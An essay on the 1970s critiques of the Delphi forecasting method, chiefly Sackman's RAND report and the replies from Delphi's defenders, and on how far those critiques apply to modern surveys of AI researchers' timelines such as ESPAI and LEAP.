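# The 1970s critiques of the Delphi method and surveys of AI researchers

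## What is a Delphi study, and what is a survey of AI researchers?

In a Delphi study, organisers poll experts anonymously in two or more rounds and send them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, devised the method in the early 1950s for a military problem and adapted it in the 1960s to forecast technology. In 1974 Harold Sackman, also at RAND, concluded that the method was unscientific and that its users should drop it. In surveys of AI researchers, experts similarly forecast when machines will match or surpass human beings. Sackman's objections apply to these surveys only as far as the two procedures are alike, and in some respects they are quite different.

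### Why RAND wanted a new way to ask experts

*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes the first Delphi exercise, in which seven experts had to choose the best set of industrial targets for atomic bombs and estimate how many bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals, with interviews after the first and third. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest by the end. However, the experts never agreed on what to bomb, and steel was the only industry on all their lists.

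Nobody could look up the answer to such a question or calculate it from an accepted theory, so somebody had to use judgment. This was usually left to a committee, and Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, gave three reasons to distrust committees. Psychologists had found that a group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that success in swaying the group has no significant correlation with competence in the problem. Much of what people say in meetings is irrelevant or repetitive, and groups reward compromise. The Delphi method addresses all three problems. Participants answer anonymously in writing, so nobody can dominate by talking. The organisers filter out irrelevant and repetitive material before giving feedback to the group. A statistical summary replaces the agreed statement, so nobody has to compromise for the exercise to end.

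Besides these reasons for questioning experts separately, RAND had a philosophical argument for believing them about the future. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, Helmer-Hirschberg (who usually published as Olaf Helmer) and Rescher (1960) argued that explaining a past event and predicting a future one have the same logical structure in the exact sciences. In the inexact sciences, among which they counted engineering, medicine and most social science, the two differ in structure, so these fields may develop instruments specifically for prediction. The systematic use of expert judgment is one such instrument. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, also attribute to Helmer the claims that a prediction needs no strict logical derivation and that local, tacit and personal knowledge is crucial to foresight. Brown made the point in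 practical terms, writing that an expert, such as a medical diagnostician or an investment counsellor, has a large store of background knowledge and "a cultivated sensitivity to its relevance", which informs the expert's intuition.

The argument shows that consulting experts can be reasonable where no theory is available. It is less clear that this applies to forecasts of the distant future, because a doctor soon learns how many diagnoses were right, while someone forecasting the year 2000 in 1964 gets no such feedback. RAND's forecasters also had a more modest argument. They said that governments already relied on guesses to make plans reaching ten to fifty years ahead, and that a systematic guess by knowledgeable people should improve on a casual one.

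### One study from start to finish

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the method to forecast the next fifty years. They set up a separate panel for each of six topics: scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space progress, war prevention and weapon systems. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these respondents had ties to RAND, with 35 working there and seven more serving as consultants. The other 40, including six Europeans, had no connection with RAND. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 completed forms per round.

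In the first questionnaire for the panel on scientific breakthroughs, for example, members listed inventions and discoveries that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the suggestions to 49 items, where an item is a single question or event description in a questionnaire. In the second round, each member divided 100 percentage points of probability for each item among successive periods, from 1965 to 2013 and beyond. The organisers used these figures to calculate the year by which each member gave the event an even chance of having happened.

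They then put the years in order. The median is the middle year, and the interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the interquartile range was 1972 to 1988.

Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on ten of the 49 items, including weather forecasts. In the third questionnaire, they reported the consensus on these and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They also picked 17 of the other 39 items that seemed to deserve more work, reworded some of them, and sent them back with a note on the panel's current opinion. Members whose new date was unusually early or late had to give a reason. In the fourth questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer presented the majority's opinion alongside the minority's reasons and asked for dates again. For instance, the panel read that a minority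 expected the wide use of drugs to change personality to be fifty years away or more, because research had barely begun and a hostile public would slow it down.

Two of the items went through all these stages. The table gives each median, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Item | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
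| Wide use of personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The ranges narrow, as intended, but the median in the second row moved 67 years in a few months, during which pharmacology cannot have changed much. The organisers had changed the wording between rounds, and the panel's membership had also changed. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had narrowed the ranges, and they were even less sure that it had shifted the medians.

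The final product was a chart for each of the more technical panels. Each item had a bar that ran from the lower to the upper quartile and peaked at the median. The science chart held 31 events, from cheap desalination of sea water to the use of telepathy in communications. Gordon and Helmer also used the panels' dates to write short sketches of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. When they had asked a question more than once, the last interquartile range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the first. Ranges were still wider for more distant events. On average, the range was about as long as the wait until the median date, so an event with a median of 2000 would typically have a range from about 1988 to 2024.

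They acknowledged faults in their study. Panel membership had fluctuated, perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and people had answered outside their competence. They also conceded that they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority opinions, which left some force in the complaint that medians hide far-sighted dissent. In their defence, they argued that ambiguity, uneven expertise and bias affect every use of expert opinion, and informal uses at least as much.

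### Agreement, reliability and validity

A panel can agree and still be wrong. Testing theory distinguishes a questionnaire's reliability, which is how far it gives the same result when repeated, from its validity, which is how far it measures what it claims to measure. A forecast is valid to the extent that it matches what happens. Dalkey used "reliability" differently, to describe the spread of the estimates. By that definition, a Delphi study becomes more reliable just because its estimates converge, which assumes without evidence that agreement makes them more trustworthy.

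To measure reliability in the usual sense, one puts the same question to a second panel. Gordon and Helmer came close to doing this when both their science panel and their automation panel estimated when a direct link between brain and computer would extend human intelligence. The medians were fairly close, at 2020 and 2010, but the interquartile ranges were wide, running from 1990 to never in one panel and from 1985 to 2600 in the other. The panels also weren't fully separate, since every respondent received all six sets of questionnaires and some answered more than one.

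Validity is harder to test, because one has to wait to see whether a forecast comes true. RAND's researchers tried to avoid the wait by asking questions whose answers they could look up in an almanac. Dalkey reported that the median answer to such questions moved towards the true one more often than not. He claimed less for long-range forecasts, writing that "all we can say is that opinions do converge". His later paper, Dalkey (1968), *Experiments in Group Prediction*, adds that most of the convergence comes between the first round and the second.

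None of this slowed the method's spread. Brown lists a study of educational reform at the University of California, Los Angeles, a business forecasting test in which Delphi groups beat groups using ordinary methods, and an exercise in which 27 technologists at the technology company TRW helped estimate dates for some 400 future events. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, credits the RAND and TRW studies of the mid-1960s with much of the early impetus for futures research.

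### The surveys of AI researchers

One item on Gordon and Helmer's automation panel could appear in an AI survey today. It began as a question about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. The organisers found this too loose and replaced it with a question about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer to this version was 1995, with an interquartile range from 1985 to 2025. In the last round, the organisers explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to printed questions, and the median moved to 1990, with a range from 1984 to 2000.

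Polls devoted to AI came later. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, published a poll of computer scientists in 1973, the year before Sackman's report. The modern series starts in 2009. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists earlier expert surveys from 2009, 2011, 2012–13 and every year from 2016 to 2019. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the 2012–13 survey, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the one in 2019.

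The best-known surveys of AI researchers are the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran with colleagues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round ran from 5 to 24 October and had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. The 2022 round had 738 participants from two of those venues. To keep the 2023 questionnaire short, the organisers gave each person only some of the questions. For example, each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry. The design shows no obvious influence from Delphi, since everyone answered once, and nobody saw a summary of the others' answers and then reconsidered.

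ESPAI also calculates its headline date differently from RAND. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, average all the curves, and take the year at which the average reaches 50%. Gordon and Helmer found each person's even-chance year and then took the middle one. The two calculations can give different dates from the same answers, so an ESPAI headline date is not the middle respondent's date.

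ESPAI asks about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means, roughly, that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means the same for every occupation. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. For FAOL, the corresponding years were 2136, 2164 and 2116. Although the two events sound nearly identical, their 2023 dates are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

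ESPAI's 2023 figures did not appear in a journal until October 2025. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". They do not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists since 2025. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are people from any field chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a commercially available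 system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 don't show whether expert opinion has changed. LEAP's date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, half of the 80% chance they give it for this century, and would reach an even chance only in the later 2050s. ESPAI's date is for HLMI, which is stricter than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical tasks. LEAP's experts are also a broader group than the published researchers ESPAI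 surveyed.

### Many people once, or a few people several times

Most AI surveys poll a large population once and without feedback, whereas a Delphi study polls a small chosen panel repeatedly. In 2023 ESPAI received 1,714 answers on HLMI, while Gordon and Helmer's forecast of a machine with a high IQ came from a panel of perhaps fifteen. LEAP falls between the two because it returns to the same panel. But its waves mostly cover new subjects, and the eighth was the first to gather updates on a question from the first wave. LEAP repeated that question about nine months later to track how opinion had changed with events, whereas a Delphi round repeats a question to improve the answer.

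AI surveys may lose less than expected by leaving out the feedback. In one RAND experiment that Dalkey describes, 23 people answered twenty almanac questions and received feedback before answering again, while a control group of 11 was only told to think again. The control group's answers converged about as much on all but two questions and were just as accurate. Most of the gain seems to have come from reconsidering the answers, which a single-round survey doesn't allow either. But with feedback, the middle half of the second answers lay inside the middle half of the first on all twenty questions, compared with only thirteen without it. This would be expected if people shift towards a range they have just seen, whether because it informs them or because they feel pressure to conform.

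Only some of the 1970s criticisms therefore apply unchanged to surveys of AI researchers. Vague events, loose definitions of "expert" and forecasts that nobody checks are as much a problem in a single-round survey as in a Delphi study. The charge that the procedure pushes people to conform has to change, because ESPAI respondents never see the group's median. Any pressure must come from outside the questionnaire, from colleagues, the press or the published results of earlier surveys. The complaint about unrepresentative panels changes too. RAND's organisers picked their panelists, so critics could question those choices, whereas ESPAI's organisers invite a whole population of authors, so the concern is which of them choose to reply.

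## What did Sackman and other critics charge, and how did Delphi's defenders answer?

The most thorough attack on the Delphi method in the 1970s, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), came from RAND itself. Barry Boehm, a computer scientist, instigated the project because he thought RAND should have evaluated the method long before. The Air Force, which had sponsored the first Delphi study, paid for the work. Colleagues argued over the draft in two seminars, and detailed criticism from one colleague, Ned Feldman, led Sackman to overhaul and expand it. Peter Weiner, who took over responsibility for the project, insisted on more balance, but the conclusions remained Sackman's.

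Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies. Several hundred existed, and sponsors kept many of them private. Users had adapted the method in many ways, so he directed his critique at what he called conventional Delphi, the RAND version with anonymous rounds and statistical feedback.

Sackman first listed the method's advantages, which were mostly conveniences such as low cost and ease of use, and about 200 criticisms of it. He grouped the criticisms under ten questions and answered none of the questions in Delphi's favour, which is unsurprising because he had built them from the criticisms. His other test used rules that someone else had written.

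### Delphi and the rules for psychological tests

In 1966 the American Psychological Association published standards for educational and psychological tests, which a committee from three professional bodies had spent five years preparing. The committee listed what publishers should tell people who use their tests, and rated each requirement as essential, very desirable or desirable. Sackman reviewed the standards that seemed to apply to Delphi and found that Delphi's users neglected nearly all of them.

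One essential standard concerned tests recommended for long-term prediction. If a publisher had compared a test's scores only with something measurable at the time, it had to emphasise that nobody had established how well the test predicted. Sackman thought Delphi forecasts needed the same warning, since their organisers had seldom compared them with later events. He did not accept RAND's almanac questions as a substitute for such comparisons, because a city's population is a simple fact about the past and has little in common with a complex event decades away, except that people can have opinions on both.

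Another essential standard required the publisher of a test meant to represent a whole field to define the field and say how well the questions sample it. Sackman's example was a widely cited 1968 forecast of computer developments by Parsons and Williams, a Copenhagen firm. To meet the standard, its organisers would have had to classify the hardware, software, peripheral equipment, communications and applications of the day and match their items to the classes. Sackman rarely saw this done in Delphi studies. Without it, readers can mistake a chart of the events somebody thought to ask about for a forecast of the whole field.

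Sackman criticised Delphi researchers just as harshly for neglecting reliability. One report from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, had some fifty pages of data comparing three Delphi studies but no reliability statistic. Dalkey had done better than most by correlating two halves of his results, but the correlations were usually between 0.4 and 0.6, which Sackman considered marginal for a useful questionnaire.

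The closest thing to a direct test was a 1969 study in which two groups of experts independently dated the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Joseph Martino, a leading writer on technological forecasting, called this a high degree of consistency. Sackman disagreed. He doubled the figure to get a 95% margin of about seven years on either side of a forecast, which made a 14-year band for events expected within about 20 years.

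His band is too wide, however, because the difference between two medians contains the errors of both. If the groups were independent and equally noisy, the standard error of a single median was 3.54 divided by the square root of two, or about 2.5 years, which gives a band of about ten years. That is still a poor basis for planning something due within twenty years, so his objection holds, though less strongly. The study also tested only reliability, not validity.

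Sackman expected Delphi's users to reply that their questionnaire wasn't a psychological test, and he answered that sampling, controls, reliability and validity matter in any scientific work with human subjects. He also expected them to say that a tool, once developed, needs no new experiment each time somebody uses it. He accepted this for rulers and voltmeters but not for questionnaires, which are reliable only under conditions like those in which they were tested.

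A test score, though, describes the person who took the test, while a forecast describes the world. For example, under one of the standards a publisher should report whether scores vary with age, sex and training, so that users can interpret an individual's score. A forecaster isn't interpreting an individual's score, and needs such figures only if a different mix of people would have produced a different date. Sackman could point to some Delphi studies in which answers differed by sex or profession, so this standard partly applies to forecasts.

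Sackman's historical argument avoids the difficulty. Researchers had polled people about future events before Delphi existed, and they had worried about these same problems. Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, whose 1950 study gave Delphi's inventors some of their leads, doubted that they could generalise from their results, because they could not say what population their forecasters or their questions represented. Sackman argued that Delphi's inventors adopted this kind of polling but disregarded the warnings.

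### Ten questions about the method

Four of Sackman's ten questions concerned the items and how people answered them. He argued that a one-sentence description of a complex future event is bound to be vague, and he likened such items to inkblots because respondents can read whatever they like into them. Vague questions, in his view, produce ambiguous answers, and taking the median compounds the ambiguity. He also thought most answers were snap judgments, which organisers then presented as predictions.

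Sackman also argued that nobody had shown that experts forecast better than other informed people, or that anonymous groups were generally better than individuals or meetings. He considered it equally unproven that individuals or meetings were generally better than anonymous groups.

Sackman called Delphi's consensus "specious" because respondents could be drifting towards a median they had just seen. He thought agreement was authentic only if people had reached it by learning more and arguing the matter out. Delphi discouraged dissent, because organisers often asked for reasons only from those whose answers lay outside the middle half, so anyone who moved to the middle could stop explaining. He would instead have pressed the majority for its reasons and rewarded the outliers, especially in new fields where nobody knows much.

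Sackman charged that anonymity let everyone escape responsibility for the forecast. The director can say the results are the panel's opinion, panelists can blame unnamed colleagues for anything they dislike, and the client can claim to have followed the best advice available. He called this "circular buck-passing". Anonymity also made it easy to fill a panel with acquaintances who had an interest in promoting their field. In a 1973 study of multinational computer systems by Nanus, Wooten and Borko, most of the 56 eminent panelists worked in the field, and the organisers admitted that the panel was probably biased towards exaggerating the field's importance.

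But a Delphi organiser can disclose who took part and what qualified them, and conceal only who gave which answer, so that nobody defers to a famous name. Sackman noted that some organisers published their panelists' names, and that statistics about a panel's background would leave individual answers anonymous. An organiser can also keep everyone's answers on file and score them when the forecast dates arrive. Anonymity makes evasion easier, but most of what Sackman complained about here was poor reporting, which organisers could have corrected without giving up anonymity.

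The last of the ten questions was about Delphi's isolation from social science. *Psychological Abstracts*, an index of published psychology, listed almost no Delphi studies. Sackman said that RAND had treated the method cautiously until Gordon and Helmer's 1964 forecast made it famous, after which users took its untested assumptions for granted. He thought users avoided specialists in opinion research because proper standards would have made a cheap technique slow and expensive. The missing citations and statistics show that the isolation existed, but not that this was the motive for it.

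### The verdict and its limits

Sackman considered recommending higher standards, but decided that Delphi's assumptions were too misleading to repair. He recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that its principles and main applications were scientifically tenable. Until then, he advised anyone who wanted to question people about the future to work with social scientists trained in psychological measurement. He allowed that Delphi might have some value as an informal exercise.

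Sackman's findings were more guarded than this recommendation. He called Delphi unreliable and unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". He wrote that it was "suggested, but not proven" that the results of most Delphi studies were unreliable and invalid. He had not surveyed all the applications and acknowledged that he was reasoning from examples.

Sackman also did not systematically compare Delphi with rival forecasting techniques, a task he thought would take about ten times the effort. He called the questionnaires he wanted to use instead "demonstrably superior", but he had shown only that they met professional standards better. A client who followed his advice would have had a better documented survey but no evidence that its predicted dates were more accurate.

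### Other critics, other remedies

Several people had criticised Delphi before Sackman, although he found little published criticism. Juri Pill wrote in 1971 that the method was perhaps closer to metaphysics than to science, because it relied so heavily on intuition. He was less hostile to Delphi than this suggests. OBrien (1978) reports in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* that Pill worried that experts supply only second-hand information on social questions and that planners who rely on them may lose contact with the public. Pill saw no reason why organisers should not put their questions to ordinary people.

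Gordon Welty took a similar position for different reasons. He doubted that organisers could distinguish levels of expertise, and suspected that expertise was irrelevant when a forecast depended on cultural values. When he gave students the questions from an expert study of values, their judgments did not differ significantly from the experts'.

W. Timothy Weaver, whose criticism Sackman considered the most extensive, complained in 1972 that most Delphi studies were uncritical and promotional. He mainly objected that they gave policy-makers no reasons for their forecasts. Without an argument behind a median date, a reader can't tell whether it rests on a considered judgment, a guess or a hope. Weaver proposed dropping anonymity, statistical feedback and the pressure for consensus, and having people explain their assumptions to one another face to face. He still regarded the result as a form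 of Delphi, useful for education and exploration. Sackman replied that any resemblance to Delphi was "strictly coincidental", since Weaver had removed everything that defined the method.

Michael Bedford, a planner at the telephone company Bell Canada, came to similar conclusions after running Delphi studies himself. In a 1972 study of future communication services in the home, he classified and analysed all the panelists' written comments and found them more useful than the numbers. He then devised SPRITE (Sequential Polling and Review of Interacting Teams of Experts), a procedure intended to have contrasting groups criticise each other's assumptions rather than reach agreement.

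Derian and Morize (1973) applied factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding patterns among many correlated answers, to a panel on the future of medicine. They found clusters of experts who answered consistently with one another and differently from the rest. They argued that for a decision about an artificial heart, it matters whether researchers, clinicians and surgeons disagree, and that a single median for the whole panel hides any such disagreement. They proposed reporting the groups separately. Hill and Fowles (1975), like Sackman, examined Delphi's reliability and validity and had serious doubts about both.

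These critics agreed that a median with an interquartile range was not enough, but Sackman wanted better measurement, while Weaver and Bedford wanted better arguments and were willing to give up some measurement to get them. The two remedies can conflict, because open debate may improve people's reasons but also makes their answers depend on one another. Sackman had criticized statistical feedback for the same effect, and he never fully resolved the conflict. In his closing pages he recommended experiments with structured debate and with mixtures of private polling and meetings, none of which would have met his own requirement for independent judgments.

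### The defenders' replies

Olaf Helmer, who had helped to invent Delphi, called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. OBrien, who quotes this, adds that Helmer rejected the report completely but accepted that many other criticisms were justified. Helmer also listed questions about the method that he wanted researchers to study. Twiss, another writer on forecasting, thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely, because RAND had given them credence by publishing them.

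In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue to the responses. The journal was friendly to the method's supporters, since its senior editor, Harold Linstone, was also preparing a book on Delphi. Joseph Coates defended Delphi as a last resort for problems so complex that nobody has an adequate model of them. This is close to RAND's old argument that a systematic guess should improve on a casual one, and it has the same weakness: planners without a model can also consult one expert, hold a meeting or poll people once, and the lack of a model doesn't show that repeated rounds with feedback are better than any of these.

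Peter Goldschmidt conceded that there were many poor Delphi studies but objected to judging the method by its applications. By this distinction, Sackman's complaints about unclear items, undescribed panels and unreported reliability concern applications, because organisers can fix these faults without changing the method. Sackman's charge that statistical feedback produces agreement without understanding applies even to a well-run study, because the feedback is part of the method. But if hundreds of organisers make the same mistakes, the ease and low cost that attracted them are probably part of the reason, and a potential client has good reason to take this into account.

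Linstone and Turoff give the fullest account of what Delphi's supporters thought it was for in *The Delphi Method* (1975). They describe Delphi as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal effectively with a complex problem. On this view, forecasting is only one use among many. A group can also use Delphi to consider how to divide a budget, plan a university curriculum or set out the arguments for and against a policy. The method suits groups that are too large to meet, have no history of talking to each other, or disagree so badly that somebody has to referee.

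Linstone and Turoff refused to define the method more tightly because they thought progress stops once something becomes "explicitly definable". They called it more of an art than a science. Sackman had defined conventional Delphi in eleven points before criticising it. Their loose definition makes the method hard to criticise. Since it includes the word "effective", a supporter can always say that a failed study was not a proper Delphi.

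Delphi's defenders also openly acknowledged its failures. They said that some organisers impose their own preconceptions through the questionnaire or summarise the answers badly. Others leave disagreements unexplored, so discouraged dissenters drop out and the remaining panelists produce an artificial consensus. The defenders added that organisers underestimate the work involved and should treat respondents as consultants and pay them. Linstone's closing checklist of eight pitfalls includes illusory expertise, sloppy execution, overselling and deception. Sackman and the defenders saw many of the same faults but disagreed over whether users should correct them or abandon the method.

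Linstone and Turoff dismissed some complaints as "virtual" problems, meaning difficulties that any group activity has. Committees, too, must choose good members and have honest staff, and Linstone and Turoff thought misrepresentation was more likely to be discovered in a Delphi summary than in an ordinary group report. The comparison with committees is fair, but it is less reassuring to readers of a published Delphi forecast. A committee usually signs its report, so readers who know the members can allow for their interests, which they can't do with a median from an undescribed panel.

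### Exploration or forecast?

These exchanges reflected a disagreement about purpose. Amara and Salancik had argued in *Forecasting* that studies of the future should be held to a separate standard from science. In their view, a scientist tests a particular model of the world and so has to control anything that could spoil the test, while a researcher who studies the future tries to suggest a model good enough to let people make choices. They wrote that the two activities differ in purpose but not in rigour.

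If this is right, Sackman applied the rules for testing ideas to a method for producing them. Nobody faults a brainstorming session for lacking a reliability coefficient. But Amara and Salancik also expected people to use the result to make decisions. Someone about to spend money based on a forecast has reason to care whether it is likely to be true, whatever the forecaster's purpose.

The 1966 standards offer a way to settle the matter, because the committee wrote them for tests distributed "as a basis for practical judgments rather than solely for research". By that rule, a Delphi falls within the standards' general scope if its organisers offer its dates to planners, but not if it is purely exploratory.

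Judged this way, the defence succeeds for some studies. Nanus, Wooten and Borko said that their study of multinational computers was closer to structured brainstorming than to scientific prediction, and they claimed neither reliability nor validity for it. Sackman quoted them with apparent approval. The defence seems strongest when a Delphi has no future event to predict. Sam Scheele, who replied to Sackman in the 1975 issue, often used the method on marketing problems, where the aim was to learn how people perceived something. But such a study examines people, as a psychological test does, so Sackman's standards on sampling and reliability fit it better than they fit a technological forecast.

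Defending Delphi as an exploratory technique doesn't help in a case where the result could become a safety standard. Brownlee Haydon, a RAND colleague, pointed Sackman to such a case in a 1973 *New Yorker* article. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was using Delphi for the US government to reach a consensus on how much asbestos dust workers could safely breathe, with options from 2 to 30 fibres per cubic centimetre of air. According to the article, every health expert on the panel except a Dr Selikoff had worked as a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or received its support for research. Selikoff asked why anybody needed to guess, when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown the effects.

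Most studies lay somewhere between these cases. Gordon and Helmer, for instance, admitted their study's faults and still published its charts of dates. Sackman observed that brainstorming's advocates no longer presented their ideas as finished products, while Delphi's users put theirs into journals, dissertations, corporate reports and national plans. Linstone and Turoff unintentionally strengthened his case by acknowledging that most Delphi work was still pure forecasting, although forecasting took up only a small part of their book. The defence of Delphi as a means of communication therefore described its potential better than its usual use.

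A forecast need not meet every requirement for a psychological test. The most important requirements are the ones that let a reader judge a predicted date. The reader needs to know exactly what the event was, who answered, how much they disagreed, and whether anyone has checked similar forecasts against what happened. An organiser can provide this information and still explore. If no one has checked similar forecasts, the organiser can follow the 1966 standards and say that no one has.

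### What the experiments had shown by 1978

The communication defence includes a factual claim, that Delphi helps groups work better than other procedures do. Linstone and Turoff conceded that there had been few controlled experiments relative to how quickly the method had spread. Helmer claimed that the evidence showed Delphi to be slightly better. Four years after Sackman's report, O'Brien reviewed the research for educational planners, who had adopted the method enthusiastically, and found the evidence mixed.

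Some of the research favoured Delphi. Holland obtained more accurate group estimates from Delphi than from a committee or an ordinary questionnaire. Van de Ven found that Delphi produced more and better ideas than face-to-face discussion. Nardoni found that educational planners on a Delphi panel rated more factors as important than planners who answered a questionnaire. O'Brien counted this as better work, although a longer list of important factors isn't obviously an improvement.

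Other results counted against Delphi. Miner compared it with two other group problem-solving methods, one relying on a discussion leader and the other on a structured procedure in which members first work individually. Delphi came last in solution quality and second in how well members accepted the solutions. In California, Van Gigch and Hommes studied counsellors and psychologists who advised courts on sentencing. Delphi removed the effects of status and tone of voice that the two researchers had observed in meetings, but they still preferred a modified meeting for this kind of decision. The panelists had fixed opinions, and further rounds did little to improve the answer.

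Several experiments were unfair to one side. Campbell's 1966 thesis, which supporters often cited, compared Delphi groups with meetings that had no leader and had to follow a timetable borrowed from Delphi. Both Sackman and OBrien rejected it as a test of normal meetings. Gustafson and colleagues found no advantage for Delphi, but in their version participants received written feedback in each other's presence, so the supposedly separate respondents could influence one another.

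Sackman was inconsistent about statistical significance. When Dalkey found anonymous groups more accurate than face-to-face ones, Sackman pointed out that the difference was not statistically significant. He then reported that Farquhar's face-to-face groups had done "substantially better" than Delphi at estimating the work needed for a software project, without mentioning significance. According to OBrien, that difference was not significant either. Discounting both results weakens the support for Helmer's claim that Delphi was slightly superior and for Sackman's claim that it had performed very poorly.

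O'Brien also collected 19 studies, from 1936 to 1974, that compared anonymous questionnaire answers with answers from people who gave their names. Anonymity made no difference in 13 of them, and most of the remaining six found differences of little practical importance. These results weaken both the claim that anonymity frees people to be candid and the fear that it makes them careless. However, hiding respondents from one another, as Delphi does, is different from leaving names off a form that only a researcher will read.

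O'Brien concluded that a quarter-century of use had not established Delphi's validity. He advised planners to be more cautious and to hold it to the same critical standards as their other methods but, unlike Sackman, did not tell them to give it up.

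## Do the surveys describe events clearly enough to say when they have happened?

A predicted date can turn out right or wrong only if people can later agree on whether the event has happened. Sackman thought such agreement was impossible for most Delphi items, so he saw no sense in asking how accurate they were. The surveys of AI researchers contain some questions he might have accepted, but the events behind their headline dates are among the hardest to define precisely.

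### Inkblots of the future

Sackman likened one-sentence Delphi items to the inkblots in the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten standard blots. Psychologists have collected thousands of answers and know which are common, but they don't conclude that a blot is a butterfly because many people see one. Sackman thought Delphi organisers made this mistake when they presented the most popular dates as predictions.

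His main example was a question about when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace. A respondent could answer the sixteenth century if thinking of printed books, the late nineteenth century for the telephone, the early 1920s for radio or the 1950s for television. Someone thinking of computers might choose the mid-1970s, when computers might carry more information than other media. Someone thinking of two-way computer services in the home could answer the 1980s, or the twenty-first century for popular use of those services throughout the industrialised world.

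Sackman admitted that the example was deliberately extreme. The early answers aren't realistic, because a question about when something *will* become commonplace rules out the printing press. But a respondent in 1974 could have chosen any of the last three readings, and their dates span at least 25 years. Three people who agreed completely about the future of computing could still give these three dates, and an organiser who saw only the dates would report that they disagreed about technology.

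He found the same problem in what he considered one of the best Delphi studies, Baran's 1971 forecast of the market for two-way information services in the home. Baran described each of 30 services in about a paragraph and asked for numerical estimates, but he did not specify what equipment the services would use, how governments would regulate them or how the public would learn to use them. For a service that recorded cashless payments, the panelists' first estimates of the average transaction ranged from one cent to $100.

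A wide spread of answers doesn't prove that a question is vague, because people who understand it may not know the answer. Sackman overlooked this when he cited an experiment that McGregor published in 1938. McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party in 1936. Among those who received no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Among those who saw the true figures for earlier years, including 35,100 for 1935, the range was 33,000 to 38,000. When McGregor supplied figures five times too large, it was 160,000 to 180,000. These people all knew what a party member was, but they lacked facts and relied on whatever figures they received. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust statistical feedback, but it provides little evidence about vague wording.

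Sackman's argument about checking forecasts is stronger. An observer could record when somebody first walked on the moon, but not when "widespread use of robot services", an item from Gordon and Helmer's study, began. He contrasted such items with two engineering forecasts of the 1960s, a NASA study of output devices for communication satellites and an Air Force study of long-endurance aircraft. The forecasters stated their specifications and assumptions, established what existing equipment could do, and projected developments from there, mostly in numbers. An engineer could later compare the projections with a real device.

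Some of LEAP's questions resemble these engineering forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. Respondents saw a baseline of 2%, from a working-paper estimate that was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Even a question with a clear unit can have an uncertain starting point, and McGregor's results suggest that a different baseline might have produced a different forecast.

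### From most professions to every task

Human-level AI has no comparable unit, so survey organisers have had to define it in words. Donald Michie's poll, published in 1973, asked only about "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". For their survey of 2012–13, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted something more concrete. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it by behaviour, requiring the machine to match or exceed "a typical human" in "most human professions". They avoided "human-level" because they found the notion elusive and it met with resistance, and they avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these might have associated the questionnaire with a particular camp.

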